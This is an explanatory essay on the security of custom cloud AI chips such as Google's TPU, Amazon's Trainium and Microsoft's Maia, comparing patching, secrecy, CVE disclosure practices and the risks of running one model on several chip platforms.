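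Another advantage is that one company can design the chip and its software together. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes engineers modeling the chip, network and system software as a whole long before the first chip existed. They can find mismatches early, when they are easier to fix. But the server around a custom chip contains parts from other companies. In April and May 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported three flaws in AMD firmware that could let a malicious hypervisor undermine SEV-SNP. Google's TPU 8tx relies on an AMD host processor, so a similar flaw could weaken its security even if Google made no mistakes in the TPU.

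The owner of a custom chip can also fix flaws in the chip's firmware and driver without waiting for a supplier. Owning the chip doesn't give the same advantage for flaws in the host's software. In August 2026, Google repaired a KVM flaw on all its affected servers while customers' virtual machines kept running. It could do that because it runs the hosts, and the same method works on hosts with Nvidia GPUs.

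Even with custom chips, customers can delay fixes, because Amazon's customers install the Trainium driver themselves. In June 2025, AWS released a driver version that worked around a hardware bug in how the chip fetches the descriptions of data transfers, but only customers who installed the update got the workaround. Newer drivers were also about to drop support for the first Inferentia servers, so Amazon promised separate security patches for the old driver.

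### The argument from secrecy

The remaining argument for custom chips is that attackers can't buy one to take apart. This makes some attacks much harder, especially those that require reading the firmware or measuring the chip's power use.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company can replace a stolen key quickly, but chips already in use keep their design even after it leaks. Several companies work on a chip like Trainium3, and a spy could approach employees at any of them. Keeping the design secret therefore probably stops university researchers more reliably than it stops a foreign intelligence service.

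Much of the design of Google's TPU is public. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes five generations of the chip and reports that the basic design barely changed while the performance of the whole system grew 3,600-fold. This stability has given Google's engineers years to find mistakes, but it also gives an attacker who understands one generation a head start on the next.

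Amazon has opened up low-level programming of its Trainium chips. In April 2026, it declared the programming interface stable and added an experimental simulator that runs without a Trainium chip (AWS, 2026). An attacker could use the simulator to practice writing valid programs, but it probably doesn't reproduce flaws in the firmware or circuits.

Attackers can also rent custom chips that they can't buy. SecurityWeek describes an attack called L1TF Reloaded, in which academics showed they could extract a web server's secret key on a Google Cloud server reserved for a single customer. Renting the whole server let them test the attack on a real cloud without touching other customers' data. However, they attacked an ordinary processor, which researchers can also buy and study on their own, while someone who rents a TPU can't prepare that way.

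### The case against

The main argument against custom chips is that few outsiders test them. But a small team with the source code can do better than many outsiders without it, as Google's review of Intel's TDX suggests. Companies also find serious flaws in their own services. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft found all three vulnerabilities through internal testing, including one with the maximum severity score of 10. However, internal teams have deadlines and shared assumptions, and their employer can move them to other work.

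Custom chips can also need newer software, which is a security concern mainly for Maia and for recent additions such as TorchTPU, which Google is developing with Meta so that customers can run PyTorch programs on TPUs. The rest of Google's TPU software is less of a concern because the company has used TPUs for more than a decade. A container that Amazon released in July 2025 for training on its chips had two known high-severity flaws, according to its release notes (AWS, 2025). Those flaws came from a general machine learning library, so they are little evidence about the security of Amazon's chip software.

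With a custom chip, one company writes the code, runs it and decides whether a reported problem counts as a flaw. PC Perspective's *Great, Now Google Is Getting Miserly On Bug Bounties* (2026) describes how Justin O'Leary reported a way around Google Cloud's access controls. Google first replied "Good catch!" and later denied that there was a flaw. The security firm Tenable had a similar dispute with Microsoft over an Azure flaw. TechTarget reports that Microsoft reclassified it from a security issue to a "best practice recommendation" shortly before publication.

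Neither dispute was about a chip, and Nvidia also makes such judgments, as when it dismissed the leaks between MIG partitions as too coarse to be a security issue. Researchers who disagree can publish their attack, and anyone with the same GPU can repeat it, but outsiders can't check who was right about a cloud service once the company has changed it.

Customers who write low-level code can expose a chip and its compiler to inputs that the designers never tried. This can help attackers, but it also reveals mistakes. Anthropic traced some of Claude's bad answers in 2025 to a hidden bug in the TPU compiler. Customers like Anthropic test rigorously, but they mostly look for wrong answers and slow programs rather than security flaws.

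### The public record

Published flaws in custom cloud chips are remarkably scarce:

| Accelerator | Published flaws | Who installs the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 14 in the May 2026 bulletin, 114 in September's | Owners and customers |
| AMD MI300X | Three in a February 2025 bulletin | Owners |
| Google's phone TPU | Seven in December 2025, three in June 2026 | Phone owners |
| Google's cloud TPU | None in 42 Google Cloud bulletins from February 20 to August 7, 2026 | Mostly Google |
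| Trainium and Inferentia | Apparently none that name the chips or their driver | Customers for the driver, Amazon for firmware |
| Maia | Apparently none | Microsoft |

The Nvidia figures include software for dividing up GPUs, and the AMD figure comes from a single bulletin, so the table can't be used to rank the two companies. Trainium machines have had published flaws in Linux, and the unnamed AWS accelerator in *Speed Kills* might also be an exception.

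Google Cloud's other CVEs follow the same pattern. Radical Notion's *What is the GoogleCloud CNA?* lists the products with the most CVEs as Looker, Looker Studio, Apigee, BigQuery and a library for AI developers, all of which are software rather than TPUs.

The last column of the table probably explains much of the difference. AWS's *CVE-2026-85028* (September 2026) describes a flaw in the company's kit for programming FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips that customers can rent. The installer gained administrator privileges and then read a file from a folder that any user could change. Amazon had to tell customers about the flaw because they had to install a new version of the kit. It does not need to tell them when it repairs its own firmware.

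### Flaws that providers fix themselves

Cloud companies traditionally said nothing about flaws in their services unless customers had to act. Microsoft acknowledged this in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) and promised a CVE for every critical flaw in its cloud services, even if it has already fixed the flaw. Google Cloud made a similar promise later that year, according to Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

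Amazon uses a different test. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* policy requires a CVE only if a flaw scores at least 4.0 out of 10 and either customers need to act or assess the effect, or the flaw could become public. If Amazon's engineers found and repaired a flaw in Trainium's firmware and nobody else knew about it, the policy might not require a CVE.

A brief from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, argues that these arrangements distort the public data. Critical flaws are only a small part of the total, and the provider decides which ones are critical. A flaw without a CVE also can't enter CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, so the US government loses one of its main ways to warn people. Dark Reading's *Why some cloud services vulnerabilities are so hard to fix* describes an earlier rule that stopped other organizations from assigning a CVE to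 a provider's service, so researchers couldn't always get one when the provider stayed silent.

Google's bounty payments suggest that many reported flaws never appear in the CVE records. The Atlantic Council reports that Google's cloud program paid $3,574,399 in a year. The highest possible reward was $151,515, so the program paid for at least 24 reports. Most rewards are far below the maximum, so the true number is probably much higher. Radical Notion counts only 21 Google Cloud CVEs in two years.

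Google sometimes publishes more than it promised. In June 2026, it announced flaws in Firebase Studio and App Engine that it had already fixed, although it rated them high rather than critical. Some of its bulletins also describe flaws that have no CVE.

A CVE record may reveal very little about a flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53767* (2025) concerns Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and its summary only repeats the title, "Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability". The record classifies the flaw as one that makes a server send requests on an attacker's behalf. It doesn't include which part of the service was at fault or what the attacker could reach.

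### What an empty record can show

Suppose a chip's software has N flaws, and each has a chance q of becoming public. For that to happen, someone has to find the flaw and someone has to publish it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that none becomes public is:

P(none) = (1 − q)^N

For example, a chip's software might be carefully written, with 20 flaws, or carelessly written, with 100. A customer with no other information might at first consider the two equally likely, and then learn that the chip has no published flaws.

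| Chance that a flaw becomes public | Empty record with 20 flaws | Empty record with 100 flaws | Customer's new estimate that the software is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 52% |

In the first row, the lack of published flaws is reassuring, because careless software would probably have produced at least one. In the second row, the customer learns almost nothing from that lack.

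The phone TPU suggests that cloud TPUs are closer to the second row. Google makes both, but anyone can buy a Pixel phone, and its owner has to install updates. Two bulletins list ten flaws in the phone TPU. This doesn't mean that the cloud TPU has ten similar flaws, since the chips have different designs and phones face malicious apps, but the flaws make it hard to believe that Google's accelerator teams don't make such mistakes.

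The lack of published flaws in Trainium's driver is somewhat better evidence. Customers install that driver, so Amazon's policy would normally require a CVE for a significant flaw in it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the firmware.

Nvidia's long list of known flaws is also hard to interpret, because its length depends partly on how many people search the code. The list therefore doesn't show whether Nvidia's chips have more flaws than TPUs or fewer.

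### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Google is now giving up some of the secrecy around its chips. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) announced that Google would deliver TPUs to selected customers' own data centers. *Google Further Encroaches on Nvidia’s Turf With New AI Chip Push*, by Efrati, Woo and Gardizy, reported that Google had pitched this to Meta and large financial institutions. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* says that Anthropic, one such customer, has TPU systems in its own data centers, and that Google also sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* also reports partnerships with Oracle and Crux AI.

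More people will therefore be able to touch a TPU, including technicians, contractors and anyone who handles broken or retired machines. Some could attach measuring equipment to the board or the host's memory. The effect on security depends on whom the customer fears. An AI company that keeps TPUs in its own building no longer has to trust Google's guards and technicians with its weights, but it needs to employ guards and technicians who are just as good. If Oracle runs the building, the AI company has to trust Oracle's staff as well as Google's chip.

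Fixes may also take longer to reach TPUs outside Google's buildings. For comparison, when Google disclosed a flaw in its business analysis software, Looker, in July 2026, customers using Google's hosted version did not need to do anything, but those running Looker on their own servers had to install one of eight corrected versions. It is unclear who will install firmware on TPUs outside Google's buildings. If customers do it, some will delay, as they do with Nvidia's updates, and a partner between Google and the customer would add another step.

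On the other hand, outside customers need more documentation and working software. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe a rapid opening of the TPU software to outsiders and expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. A customer of that size has the resources to examine the chips closely and good reason to do so.

Google will also have to tell customers about any flaw they need to fix themselves, even if it isn't critical. More TPU flaws may then become public, as with the phone TPU. Those flaws might have been there for years, so a sudden increase in reports wouldn't mean that the chips had become less safe.

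### One model on three kinds of chip

A company can also avoid relying on a single type of chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company runs Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. A flaw in one type exposes only part of the service, but Anthropic must secure three sets of drivers, compilers and firmware.

Which effect matters more depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose each kind of chip has a 10 percent chance per year of a flaw that lets an attacker take over every server that uses it. Suppose also that the flaws are independent, every server can run the same model, and the company divides users' requests equally among the chips.

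| Outcome in a year | One kind of chip | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can copy the model's weights | 10% | 27% |
| An attacker can stop the whole service | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average share of requests exposed | 10% | 10% |

If a service runs on three platforms, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being broken, a thief needs to break only one, so the chance of theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. To stop the whole service, an attacker has to break all three, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. The average share of exposed requests is the same as with one platform because incidents are three times as common but a third as large.

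Real platforms aren't independent, because they share Linux, Kubernetes and often serving software such as vLLM, and one flaw in that code can affect all of them. The Atlantic Council also cites research showing that separately developed cloud services can have similar flaws because they use the same open-source code or similar designs. Using three types of chip therefore protects less against a shutdown than the table suggests. A company can reduce this overlap by writing separate software for each chip, as Anthropic did with its engine for Trainium, but its engineers then have more code to secure.

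Running a model on several platforms can also make problems harder to recognize. In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output of three models, and a bug in the TPU compiler affected a fourth, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that he hadn't realized how much complexity the mix of platforms added.

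These were accidents, but an attacker who altered the answers on one platform might benefit from the same confusion. A second platform could help expose the attack, though, because engineers can send the same prompt to both and compare the results. The chips round numbers differently, so small differences are normal and the comparison would work best against large changes.

A company can limit the risk of theft by keeping its most sensitive model on one kind of chip and using all three kinds only for models it has already released. It would then have fewer chips available for the sensitive model, and a flaw in that platform could force it to take the model offline.
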